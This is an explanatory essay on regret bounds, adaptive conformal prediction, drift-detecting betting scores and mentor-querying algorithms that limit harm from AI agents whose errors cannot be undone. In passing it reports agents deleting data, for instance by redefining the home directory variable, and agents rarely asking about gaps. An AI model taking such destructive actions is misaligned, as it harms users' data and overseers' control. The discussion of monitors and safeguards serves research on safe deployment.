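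Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced the Hedge algorithm in the 1990s. Every adviser starts with a weight of 1. In each round the agent picks an adviser at random, with probability proportional to weight, and follows its advice. It then learns the loss, between 0 and 1, that each adviser's advice would have caused, and multiplies that adviser's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η is a fixed learning rate.

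The proof follows the sum of the weights, which starts at N. By the same inequality that Hoeffding used for averages, each round multiplies this sum by at most exp(−η × the agent's expected loss + η²/8). After T rounds, the sum is at most N exp(−ηL + η²T/8), where L is the agent's expected total loss. It is also at least exp(−ηL*), the weight of the best adviser, whose total loss is L*. Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

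> L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A high learning rate makes the first term small and the second large. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

> L − L* ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

With a billion advisers and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 322, or 0.032 a round, even if the advisers copy one another and whatever pattern the losses follow. The bound per round is √(ln N / 2T), almost the same as the margin for choosing among N policies after T independent trials. Dropping the independence assumption barely loosens the bound because it now limits only how far the loss can exceed the best adviser's, not the size of the loss itself.

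The bound depends on the agent's random draws. If the agent is deterministic, an opponent who knows its code can assign a loss of 1 to whichever of two advisers it is about to follow and 0 to the other. The agent then loses all T rounds, while the better adviser loses at most half. In the discussion of *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists*, a commenter called it unfair that the opponent can read a deterministic agent's code but not a randomized agent's source of random numbers. Steinhardt answered that a pseudorandom generator with a hidden source is enough to keep the draws unpredictable. For a software agent, the bound therefore depends on keeping that source hidden from the opponent.

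### What the bound allows

If losses run from 0 to M instead of 0 to 1, the agent can divide them by M, run Hedge and multiply back. The bound becomes M√(T ln N / 2). If the largest loss is 1,000, for a destroyed set of accounts, the regret over a year's 10,000 actions can be as high as 322,000, equivalent to destroying 322 more sets of accounts than the best adviser would have. To guarantee an excess of at most one destroyed set per million actions, the company would need about 10 trillion actions, which would take a billion years at the same rate.

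The bound improves greatly if some adviser never causes any loss. The agent can then drop each adviser as soon as it errs and, in every round, follow one of the remaining advisers at random. Its expected loss in a round is at most M times the share of remaining advisers that it drops. Since one adviser always remains, those shares add up to at most ln N, so the total expected loss is at most M ln N. If M is the loss from destroying one set of accounts, then with a billion advisers the bound is about 21 destroyed sets, however long the agent runs. That guarantee is excellent for a spam filter, but not for an agent whose errors can't be undone.

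Low regret also doesn't help if all the advisers are bad. Adding more advisers raises the regret bound only slightly, but only up to a point. If the advisers include every possible sequence of yes-or-no choices over T rounds, then N is 2ᵀ and the bound is 0.59 a round, which is worse than guessing. So the designer still has to decide which advisers to include.

### Seeing only one loss

To run Hedge, an agent must know how much loss each adviser's advice would have caused. A real agent usually sees only the result of the command it ran. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits.

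The EXP3 algorithm, by Peter Auer and co-authors, estimates the missing losses. It divides the observed loss by the probability of choosing that action and counts every other loss as zero. If it had a 10% chance of choosing an action and lost 0.5, it records a loss of 5. Each estimate is right on average, for the same reason that importance weighting works, but it is much noisier than a real observation.

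*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives a regret bound of √(7Tk ln k) for k actions over T rounds. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 1,270, compared with 107 for Hedge. The bound now depends on the number of actions directly, not just through its logarithm. With a billion actions, it is no better than the largest possible loss until the agent has played about 145 billion rounds. The agent also has to keep trying actions to learn their losses, including any it can't undo.

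### Regret on a history the agent made

Suppose the agent deletes a shared library in its first round, and every later command fails as a result. Ordinary regret compares the agent with an adviser in each round, given everything the agent has already done. The adviser's commands would also fail without the library, so the agent's regret is almost zero, even though an adviser in charge from the start would have kept the library and lost nothing.

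Arora and colleagues point out that the comparator's loss describes an impossible situation, in which the world reacts to the agent's actions while the comparator secretly plays different ones. An algorithm could even keep its regret low by finding an action that makes every option bad in the next round and repeating it. The comparator would then do badly too, so low regret wouldn't show that the algorithm had chosen well. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) similarly concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts to the player.

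The loss in round t, fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ), may depend on all the agent's actions x₁, …, xₜ up to then. Ordinary regret compares the agent's total loss with the sum of fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y) for the best fixed action y. Policy regret replaces that sum with the sum of fₜ(y, …, y), the total loss if the agent had played y from the beginning. The two regrets are equal when earlier actions don't affect later losses.

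Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every adaptive opponent. The opponent selects an action that the agent has some probability p of choosing first. All losses are 0 in the first round. If the agent started with the selected action, every action has a loss of 1 in each later round. Otherwise, all losses remain 0. The agent's expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1), while always playing any other action would give a loss of 0. With ten actions, the opponent can find one with p of at least 10%, so expected policy regret is at least about 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. The average regret per round doesn't shrink as T grows. Ordinary regret stays at zero because all actions have the same loss in any given round.

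The opponent in this proof does not have to act strategically after the first round. It only has to make the effect of one action permanent, as happens when someone deletes a file that has no backup.

Arora and colleagues show that a guarantee is possible again when the losses an opponent sets depend only on the agent's current action and the previous m. With a cost for switching actions, for example, m is 1. They group the rounds into batches of length τ > m. The agent repeats a single action throughout each batch, then gives its learning algorithm the batch's average loss. Earlier batches can affect only the first m rounds of a new one, after which the losses are the same as if the agent had always played that action.

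If the original algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the batched version has policy regret of at most

> τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer batches reduce the effect of the past, but they leave the algorithm fewer chances to learn. With the best batch length, EXP3's policy regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary regret. With ten actions, a million rounds and a memory of one, the bound is about 0.11 a round, against 0.013 for ordinary regret. The agent doesn't need to know the memory length m, but the bound grows with it. With a memory of ten and the same batches, the bound rises to about 0.6 a round.

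## Guarantees when the environment drifts

A regret bound for arbitrary sequences holds however the world changes, but it can become useless because the comparator stays fixed. Suppose the company's agent can free disk space with either of two cleanup scripts. In the first half of the year, script A always fails and script B always works. Then an operating-system update reverses this. Over 10,000 runs, each script would fail 5,000 times if used alone. An agent that also fails 5,000 times has zero regret, even though switching scripts once would have avoided every failure. Hedge's bound allows about 59 more failures.

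An environment is nonstationary if the probabilities that govern it change over time. An engineer can sometimes correct for a change by reweighting old data if the agent's own policy caused it, but not if the change came from outside and its size is unknown.

Calibration sets go out of date in the same way. Suppose the engineer chose a threshold of 0.85 because 10% of past scores exceeded it, and after the update 40% do. Her prediction sets now miss 40% of the time. More data from before the update would only help her estimate the old threshold more precisely.

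### Competing with a moving target

Dynamic regret compares the agent with the best action in each round. No learner can keep it low on every sequence, so Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, limit the total change in expected losses to a variation budget V. The total is the sum, over rounds, of the largest change in any action's expected loss since the previous round.

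The reversal of the two scripts uses 1 unit of the variation budget, as does a steady drift of 0.0001 per round over 10,000 rounds. Pure noise uses none of it, because the budget and the comparator both depend on expected losses.

Their method restarts an ordinary learning algorithm every Δ rounds so that it forgets old data. If the algorithm's regret against the best fixed action is G(Δ) over Δ rounds, its dynamic regret over T rounds is at most

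> (T/Δ) × G(Δ) + 2ΔV,

with T/Δ rounded up. The first term adds up the ordinary regret of all the batches. The second covers the gap between the best fixed action in a batch and the best action in each round. Suppose expected losses change by a total of v within a batch. The action that was best in the first round can get worse by at most v, and any rival can improve by at most v, so that action is never more than 2v from the best. This adds at most 2vΔ per batch, and the values of v add up to at most V.

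With short batches, the algorithm discards old data sooner but has less time to learn. If ordinary regret over a batch of Δ rounds grows as √Δ, the best batch length is proportional to (T/V)^(2/3), and dynamic regret grows as V^(1/3)T^(2/3). For Hedge with ten options, 10,000 rounds and V = 1, restarting about every 190 rounds gives a bound of about 1,160, or 0.12 a round, compared with a total of 107 against the best fixed option. If V is 100, the dynamic bound at the best batch length rises to 0.54 a round.

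For convex losses and noisy feedback, Besbes and colleagues prove that no policy can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The proof divides the rounds into blocks and randomly picks one of two nearly identical loss functions for each block. In a block of H rounds, the learner can't reliably detect a difference of about 1/√H, so it loses about √H per block, or T/√H in total. Shorter blocks make the learner lose more in total but use more variation, and the shortest blocks that V permits are about (T/V)^(2/3) rounds long. Substituting this length for H in T/√H gives V^(1/3)T^(2/3) again. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) uses the same construction for a related problem.

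If the environment drifts at a constant rate, the total drift V grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, and so does the worst-case regret of every policy. The agent's average excess loss per round therefore never shrinks to zero in the worst case, however long it runs. This average loss grows as the cube root of the drift rate, so halving it requires the drift to be eight times slower.

The restart method also requires the value of V in advance. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) gives a method that achieves the same rate without it. But the size of the guarantee still depends on V, which the company can't know when it decides whether to deploy.

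Another approach requires low regret on every interval of time, measured against the best fixed option for that interval. Amit Daniely and co-authors introduced such "strongly adaptive" algorithms in 2015. These run many copies of a learner, started at different times, and give more weight to copies that have done well recently. Regret on an interval grows as the square root of its length, apart from logarithmic factors. An agent with this guarantee would have to switch scripts soon after the update. The guarantee is weak for short intervals, though. Even without the logarithmic factors, Hedge's formula for ten options allows a regret of 3.4 over ten rounds, so an agent could do avoidable damage with three commands out of ten and stay within the bound.

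### Adaptive conformal inference

Prediction sets can also adjust as the world changes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate α with a working level αₜ. For command t, the threshold is the score that a share 1 − αₜ of the calibration scores don't exceed, so a lower αₜ gives larger sets. The engineer then checks whether the set contained the true outcome. She sets errₜ to 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and updates the level:

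> αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

With a target of α = 0.1 and a step size of γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and each hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits offset one miss.

The proof first shows that αₜ can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the set contains every outcome, so the next command can't be a miss and the level rises. Above 1, the set is empty, so the next command must be a miss and the level falls. Each step is smaller than γ, so the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates then gives

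> final level = α₁ + γ × (αT − number of misses).

Because the final level lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the average miss rate over T commands differs from α by at most

> (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

If the level starts at 0.1, the bound for 10,000 commands is 0.905/50, or about 0.018, so the company will see between 819 and 1,181 misses. The result needs no assumption about the data, so it holds even if an opponent chooses every outcome. But the engineer has to learn after each command whether the set missed, which is hard if users notice a deleted file only months later.

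In practice the method also keeps coverage near its target over shorter periods. Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of 12 stocks and tracked coverage over windows of 500 trading days. With a fixed α, coverage fell far below its 90% target for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, it stayed close to the target for all 12. They also replayed the 2020 US election night with about 3,000 counties ordered by time zone. Coverage with a fixed α dropped sharply whenever the time zone changed, while coverage with the adaptive method stayed near 90%.

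### What a correct average permits

Suppose the agent runs 1,800 routine commands that all have the same low score. Every set is right, and αₜ climbs from 0.1 to 1. Then a storage migration gives the next 200 commands a high score. If the engineer calibrates on all the commands so far, every one of those 200 sets misses, and αₜ falls back to 0.1. The average miss rate is exactly 10%, but at 10,000 commands a year, all the misses fall in one week, after nine weeks without any.

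A step size ten times larger shortens this pattern to 180 hits and 20 misses. But it also makes the sets erratic, because three misses in a row take the level from 0.1 to below 0, where the set contains every outcome. Gibbs and Candès show that the best step size depends on how fast the environment changes, which the engineer usually doesn't know. They also prove that coverage is close to the target at a typical step if the changes are small and follow a certain random model, but this result brings back assumptions about the world.

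*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes a rule that meets the target without using any data. It predicts the largest possible value whenever coverage so far is at or below the target, and the smallest possible value otherwise. For the company's monitor, this means listing all four outcomes for about nine commands in ten and none for the rest, so the sets are useless for making decisions. Over 10,000 commands, the rule's coverage is still within 0.01 percentage points of 90%, a guarantee about 200 times tighter than that of adaptive conformal inference.

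### Correcting past mistakes

Perdomo and Recht's survey explains why such rules work. Defensive forecasting, which Vovk and two co-authors introduced in 2005, chooses each prediction to offset the errors of earlier ones. Suppose a forecaster has to predict each day whether a server will fail, and her score is the gap between her average prediction and the failure rate. She predicts no failure on the first day and then repeats the previous day's result. After T days, her predictions add up to the number of failures through day T − 1. That differs from the number through day T by at most one, so the gap is at most 1/T.

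If the server fails on every even-numbered day, she is wrong every day after the first, but her score is still nearly perfect.

The general method keeps a running total of past errors and picks a prediction that can't push the total further from zero by more than a controlled amount, whatever happens next. In adaptive conformal inference, αₜ serves as this running total. Perdomo and Recht stress that such theorems don't depend on the assumption that the past resembles the future. Without that assumption, however, the record isn't informative about the next command.

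They also show that if the data are independent draws from one distribution, the forecaster can randomly pick one of the prediction rules her algorithm used along the way. That rule's expected error on a new case is no larger than the average error guaranteed for the sequence. Without some assumption linking past and future data, a company can use the bound to plan for a year of small, repairable errors, but not to decide whether the next deletion is safe.

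### Better guarantees for adaptive sets

One way to rule out useless sets is to require correct coverage within chosen groups of cases, such as home-directory commands, as well as overall. Perdomo and Recht give a randomized method that controls coverage on many such groups at once if the outcomes' distributions are smooth enough. Under this requirement, always predicting the largest or smallest value no longer works.

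Other researchers use regret. The conformal update is closely related to gradient descent on the pinball loss. For a 10% miss rate, this loss is 0.9 times the gap between threshold and score when the threshold is too low, and 0.1 times the gap when it is too high. Suppose every score is 0.5. A rule that sets the threshold to 1 nine times in ten and to 0 otherwise has exactly 90% coverage but an average loss of 0.09. A fixed threshold of 0.5 has no loss, so a good regret bound excludes the useless rule. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) turns bounds on this loss into bounds on how far the working level is from the ideal one over short periods. The size of the shift can be unknown, but the scores' distribution must be smooth.

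A fixed step size also keeps the threshold moving forever, even when the data are stable. In 2024, Angelopoulos and two co-authors proposed steps that shrink over time, which lets the threshold settle in that case. The average coverage bound still holds for arbitrary data, but it loosens as the steps shrink, and the threshold reacts more slowly to a late change.

Small sets are harder to guarantee. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) compares an algorithm's intervals with the shortest fixed interval that would have reached the target coverage. On exchangeable data, an algorithm can match that interval's length with almost no extra misses. On arbitrary data, keeping the length within a factor μ of the best can multiply the number of misses by about log(1/w)/log μ, up to a constant factor, where w is the smallest interval width that matters. For w = 0.001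 and μ = 5, this ratio is about 4.3. The paper also shows that earlier methods in the style of Gibbs and Candès can't guarantee short intervals, and that no single algorithm is best for both kinds of data.

*The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) studies a stricter limit, under which the misses so far may never exceed a share α of the commands so far. With α = 0.1, the first nine sets must contain every outcome. The limit requires larger sets even for independent data from a known distribution, because bad luck alone could break it. Under Liu's conditions, the total extra set size needed by a date T fixed in advance grows only as log T. Keeping the expected extra size low at every date raises the rate to T^(1/3). This limit still permits the nine quiet weeks followed by the week of misses, since 200 misses after 1,800 hits never take the overall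 rate above 10%.

Besanson (2026) tested adaptive conformal inference on AI workloads in *Green SARC*, a system that limits what agents spend by predicting how many tokens each action will use. Besanson calibrated the predictions on short chatbot conversations and applied them to long ones. With a fixed threshold, the predicted upper limits on token use held for 98.8% of responses against a target of 90%, so they were too high and the system would have blocked affordable actions. Adaptive conformal inference brought this share to 90.0%. However, with 29,314 responses and Besanson's step size of 0.02, the theorem already guarantees a share within about 0.16 percentage points of the target. The test also used chat logs rather than records of agents at work, and the errors concerned cost rather than harm.

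### Betting that something has changed

The company could also keep its fixed threshold and use betting scores to watch for signs that it no longer works. Unlike an ordinary 5% significance test, betting scores can be checked after every command without making an eventual false alarm almost certain.

Suppose the company believes that the agent's outage rate is at most 0.1%. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the rate has risen to 1%. Each outage multiplies her wealth by 10, and each command without one multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, her expected wealth after the next command equals her current wealth, and if the rate is lower, she expects to lose. So if the company is right, her wealth is a nonnegative supermartingale, meaning that it never falls below zero and its expected next value, given the past, is never above its current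 value.

Such a quantity, starting at 1, has a probability of at most 1/c of ever reaching c (Ville's inequality, 1939). Suppose the gambler quits as soon as she has c dollars. Her expected wealth is still at most $1, but it is also at least c times the probability that she gets there, so that probability is at most 1/c. If the company raises an alarm at $100, the chance of ever raising a false one is at most 1%. This holds even if the engineer checks after every command and stops whenever she likes.

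The inequality limits the chance of a false alarm, but it doesn't limit how often the alarm misses a real change or sounds late. If the outage rate jumps to 1% on the first day, the alarm takes about 400 commands on average, during which about four outages occur. If the jump follows 1,000 clean commands, the gambler's wealth has shrunk to about $0.0001, and earning it back takes roughly 640 more commands. Engineers can avoid this extra delay by regularly starting new bets, but they then control the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one.

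Conformal prediction can supply the bets when nobody has a specific failure rate in mind. Each new case gets a p-value based on how its score ranks among earlier ones. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a gambler can't expect to profit by betting on them. But this test also raises alarms about harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that uses a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening infection. An influx of young adults, whose risk is low and easy to predict, shouldn't trigger an alarm, but a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children should.

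One method reweights past cases to match the new mix of inputs, then tests for drift by betting only on what the reweighting can't explain. A second test bets on the inputs alone. If both tests come out ahead, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to work. If only the first does, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, covering medical spending, bike rentals and superconductors. With the chance of a false alarm limited to 1%, the method needed 116 to 190 observations on average to detect a harmful change. An earlier betting method that tracked the miss rate directly needed 537 to 803. The unweighted conformal test was about as fast as the new method, so the advantage of weighting is fewer needless alarms.

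The theorem assumes that each new case may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. The first four versions of the paper left out this assumption. Prinster and colleagues found the gap while using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to review the theory, and the correction doesn't affect their experiments. An agent whose next command depends on the result of its last one would usually violate the assumption. Even where the method applies, 116 to 190 observations take four to seven days to collect at the company's rate of about 27 commands a day, and the agent keeps acting on outdated thresholds until the alarm.

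## Irreversible errors and asking for help

Adaptive thresholds, Hedge and betting scores all learn from errors, so they require an agent that can recover from its errors. For example, an alarm after four days does not help if the first error destroyed the only copy of the accounts.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes what it calls the Heaven or Hell problem, in which an agent has two actions that it has never tried. In every later round, one leads to a high reward and the other to a low reward, and the agent cannot reverse either action.

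Let p be the probability that the agent picks the first action. The agent ends up in Hell with probability p if the first action leads there, and with probability 1 − p in the mirror-image world, where the second action does. One of these probabilities is at least a half, so no agent can guarantee better than even odds of avoiding Hell in both worlds. If the reward per round is 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, the worst-case expected regret over T rounds is at least (T − 1)/2. More computing power doesn't help, because the two worlds look the same until the agent acts.

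Theorems that guarantee low regret must exclude this case. Many assume that the world resets at regular intervals, so Hell lasts only until the next reset. Others assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Still others use a forgiving comparator, which evaluates the agent only in the situations it reaches. By this measure, regret stops growing in Hell because all actions there are equally bad, as happened with the agent that deleted a shared library.

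Designers can also give the agent knowledge in advance, such as a policy they know to be safe. Conformal Policy Control does this with its reference policy. An agent without such knowledge can ask someone who has it.

### Why the total risk has to vanish

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that sees an input in each of T rounds and then either acts or asks a mentor. Its payoff for a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. They count any irreparable harm as a catastrophe, including a serious medical error. The product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through all T rounds without a catastrophe.

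Ordinary regret bounds make the average regret per round go to zero, which isn't enough here. If a mentor is perfectly safe and the agent runs a risk of 1 in 1,000 in each round, its average regret is only 0.001. But its chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is about 1 in 22,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as

> log(product of the mentor's payoffs) − log(product of the agent's payoffs)

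and require the total to go to zero as T grows. They call this subconstant regret. If the mentor has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's regret is 0.01, the agent's chance is about 98%.

The total is smaller for longer planned runs, because the engineer chooses the agent's settings for a given run length T and makes them stricter when T is larger. Within a single run, the total never decreases.

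The agent never observes its payoffs, because in reality it would see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor, who shows the action they would take for the current input. The share of rounds in which the agent asks for help should also go to zero, so that it becomes self-sufficient.

To learn anything from these answers, the agent has to apply them to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. For any two inputs x and x′,

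> |payoff at x of the mentor's action for x − payoff at x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × distance(x, x′),

where L is a constant. If a doctor says that it is safe to ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, ignoring a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location is probably safe too.

### When asking rarely leads to catastrophe

Local generalization alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the rate at which an algorithm queries its mentor goes to zero, its chance of avoiding catastrophe also goes to zero in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

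The proof draws inputs at random between 0 and 1 and divides this range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, which is greatest in the middle of the section. A separate coin toss for each section decides which action is safe, so the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the others. Both actions are safe at the borders, so the payoffs don't jump and local generalization still holds.

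With a million rounds, 10,000 queries, 20,000 sections and L = 1, at least half of the sections get no query. The agent has to guess there, and it guesses wrong in about 250,000 rounds. Each wrong guess carries an average 1 in 80,000 risk of catastrophe, so the agent has about a 4% chance of avoiding one. With 20,000 queries it could ask once in every section, but the opponent would then use more sections.

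### Follow the learner, but ask about unfamiliar cases

The opponent in this proof needs a mentor whose policy can match any sequence of coin tosses. The positive theorem excludes such mentors. It assumes that the engineer knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's policy, so it still requires realizability, but for the mentor instead of the world.

The class must also be simple enough to learn, which means it must have either a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner when some policy in the class is always right. If it is finite, the inputs can be arbitrary. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must be "smooth", meaning that no set of inputs is more than a fixed number of times as likely as under a uniform distribution.

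For example, a mentor might delete every folder above a certain age. The class of all such cutoffs has VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, because an opponent can keep presenting folders older than any the mentor has kept and younger than any the mentor has deleted. The guarantee for this class therefore requires smooth inputs.

The algorithm runs Hedge over a finite set of policies that approximates the class. A policy has a loss of 1 when it disagrees with the mentor. The agent asks the mentor for help in a small random share of rounds to update Hedge's weights. In the other rounds, Hedge proposes an action, and the agent finds the most similar past query in which the mentor chose that action. If the distance to that query exceeds a threshold, the agent asks for help.

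For example, let the company's agent describe each folder by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for age and one for size, and let the threshold be 0.1. The agent has asked twice. The mentor deleted a folder at (0.80, 0.30) and kept one at (0.20, 0.30). Three new folders then come up. The table lists the last one twice, once for each action that Hedge could propose:

| New folder | Proposed action | Distance to nearest case with that action | What the agent does |
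|---|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 0.34) | Delete | 0.06 | Deletes it |
| (0.45, 0.30) | Delete | 0.35 | Asks |
| (0.28, 0.30) | Delete | 0.52 | Asks |
| (0.28, 0.30) | Keep | 0.08 | Keeps it |

The last folder closely resembles one that the mentor kept, which supports keeping it but not deleting it.

Hedge limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the threshold limits how much each one adds to the risk of catastrophe. In the example, if L is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.1, a mistake adds at most 0.5 × 0.1, or five percentage points. Twenty mistakes could then add up to 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. To keep the total for twenty mistakes to at most 1%, the threshold has to fall to 0.001. If folders are spread evenly over the square, covering it at that distance takes hundreds of thousands of past cases. An agent that handles 10,000 folders a year would ask about nearly all of them in its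 first year.

The theorem shows that, with one-dimensional inputs and ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes grows as T^(1/3) but the loss from each shrinks as T^(−2/3), so the total regret falls as T^(−1/3). The number of queries grows as T^(5/6), which is slower than T.

The agent never sees the payoffs, so its behavior doesn't depend on them. The bound holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, even if the payoffs change from round to round. The agent also needs no prior over worlds, unlike a Bayesian agent that defers to a mentor.

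### Rewards in a world without resets

An agent that only avoids catastrophe could still be useless. In the later paper, Plaut and colleagues ask whether an agent can also earn high rewards in a Markov decision process, a world in which the next state depends, with fixed probabilities, only on the current state and action. They allow infinitely many states and inescapable traps, and they don't assume the agent can be reset. Earlier regret guarantees for learning from a mentor in such worlds assumed a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about every one.

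The proof has three steps, each of which turns a method for an easier problem into one for a harder problem:

1. Start with a learner that sees the right answer after every round. Ask in a random k of the T rounds, on average, and train the learner only on those. It makes at most T/k times as many mistakes as the original learner would make in k rounds.
2. Add the rule about unfamiliar cases, with a threshold distance ε. Each remaining mistake now adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe.
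3. Use the same algorithm, without changes, to earn rewards. Its regret is at most T + 1 times its total regret in the catastrophe problem.

The third step compares the agent with a mentor who was in charge from the beginning. If the agent goes to Hell and the mentor to Heaven, the regret is the full T − 1. Each time the agent's action differs from the mentor's, the probabilities of all later states can shift a little, and the proof shows that these shifts add up to no more than the total catastrophe regret. A shift can reduce the reward by at most one unit in each remaining round, which explains the factor of about T. If the catastrophe regret goes to zero, the average reward lost per round does too.

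Arora and colleagues proved that low regret, measured by this kind of comparison, cannot be guaranteed against every adaptive opponent. The mentor and local generalization make that guarantee possible here.

### How many questions that takes

For states described by n numbers, both the regret and the number of queries grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). This is always slower than T, but only barely when n is large. With all constants set to one, the query counts are:

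| Dimension n | Queries in 10,000 actions | Queries in a million actions | Actions needed before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2,200 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 20 | 8,000 | 720,000 | 10⁴² |

With 20 dimensions, the company's agent would never become self-sufficient. The true bound also contains the diameter of the visited region raised to the power n, so when n is 20, doubling the diameter multiplies this part of the bound by about a million. A language model's internal representation of a situation typically has thousands of dimensions, although the situations it meets may occupy a much simpler region.

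The safety guarantee is also demanding. If the class of policies has Littlestone dimension d, the total extra risk of catastrophe is at most LεdT/k. In two dimensions with a million actions, L = 1 and d = 1, the theorem's settings give an extra risk of up to 10% while the agent asks about roughly a tenth of its actions. Stricter settings are possible, but by the same rough estimate, lowering this limit to 1% would require the agent to ask about around 40% of its actions.

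Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent an initial set of the mentor's decisions, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking for help. The exponent is so bad because examples have to cover an n-dimensional space, not because errors are irreversible. Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for infinite-state problems in which every error is recoverable.

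### Similar situations with different dangers

Two cleanup commands can be identical except for the value of one variable, as in the accidents where a model redefined the home directory variable. Suppose the agent's encoding places two such commands 0.001 apart, and the mentor would run only the first because the second always destroys data. L must then be at least 1,000. The theorem still holds, but its bound on the harm from a mistake is 1,000 times weaker than with L = 1.

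Plaut and colleagues discuss this problem for X-rays. If the risk jumps once a spot exceeds 3 mm, a good encoding should treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as very different. They note that the agent doesn't need to know the encoding or L, only how far the current case is from the nearest relevant past one. But a reliable distance already reflects which small differences are dangerous, so this helps less than it seems to. They leave open whether standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs measure a suitable distance. They also prove that no such guarantee is possible without local generalization, even for a policy class with finite VC dimension and smooth inputs.

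When an unfamiliar case looks familiar to the agent, the harm from a mistake is no longer limited. If the agent meets ten new and dangerous cases a year, fails to recognize 5% of them as new and chooses wrongly in half of those, its yearly chance of catastrophe is about 22%. The threshold has no effect on these cases because the agent measures the wrong distance.

### Whether real agents notice what they don't know

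Most deployed agents have no explicit distance rule and rely on the model's judgment about when to ask for help. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this judgment on 300 software and database tasks. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task, which the agent could recover only by asking a simulated human the right question.

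Four leading models from early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when they had all the information. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved 5% to 39%. Their questions addressed 14% to 61% of the information gaps in the database tasks and 24% to 36% of those in the software tasks. Some models rarely noticed a gap, while others asked broad questions that didn't address the missing information.

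Many gaps became apparent only after the agent started work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could only read the task description. This is a problem when errors are irreversible, because exploring may itself cause the damage. The tests were about missing instructions rather than danger, so they are only indirect evidence about safety. Training can help, at least for smaller models. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking well-aimed questions, and it improved at both asking questions and solving tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on.

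*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found a similar weakness in tasks where a model follows possibly ambiguous instructions to place pieces. GPT-5.5 asked for clarification in 6% of turns with images and 9% of turns with text. The models' measured uncertainty was too weak a signal to trigger questions reliably.

### A mentor who is safe and has time

Regret measures only how much worse the agent does than its mentor. If the mentor destroys data once in 10,000 actions, an agent that matches this record and takes 10,000 actions a year has zero regret, but a 63% chance of destroying data at least once each year. It takes as many trials to show that a mentor is safe enough as to show that the agent is. Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that perhaps people should avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

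The theorems also assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy and answers before the agent has to act. At 10,000 actions a year, the two-dimensional estimate comes to about nine questions per working day, and the 20-dimensional one to 32. One person could answer that many, but a vendor with 3,600 such customers would face up to 115,000 questions a day. Reviewers may also tire and start approving requests they would have rejected earlier, which breaks the assumption of a fixed policy. Some decisions can't wait for an answer, such as when a car is about to hit something.

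### Abstaining when nobody can answer

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. Abstaining always has a reward of 0, while acting has a reward of at most 1 and can cause an arbitrarily large loss. The agent starts with a policy that works well in one familiar situation, and its reward changes gradually with distance from that situation.

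There are two proven limits. If inputs can be so unfamiliar that their average distance is infinite, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. And when every input is at distance T, where T is the number of rounds, no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that average regret goes to zero, because the agent has no safe place to experiment.

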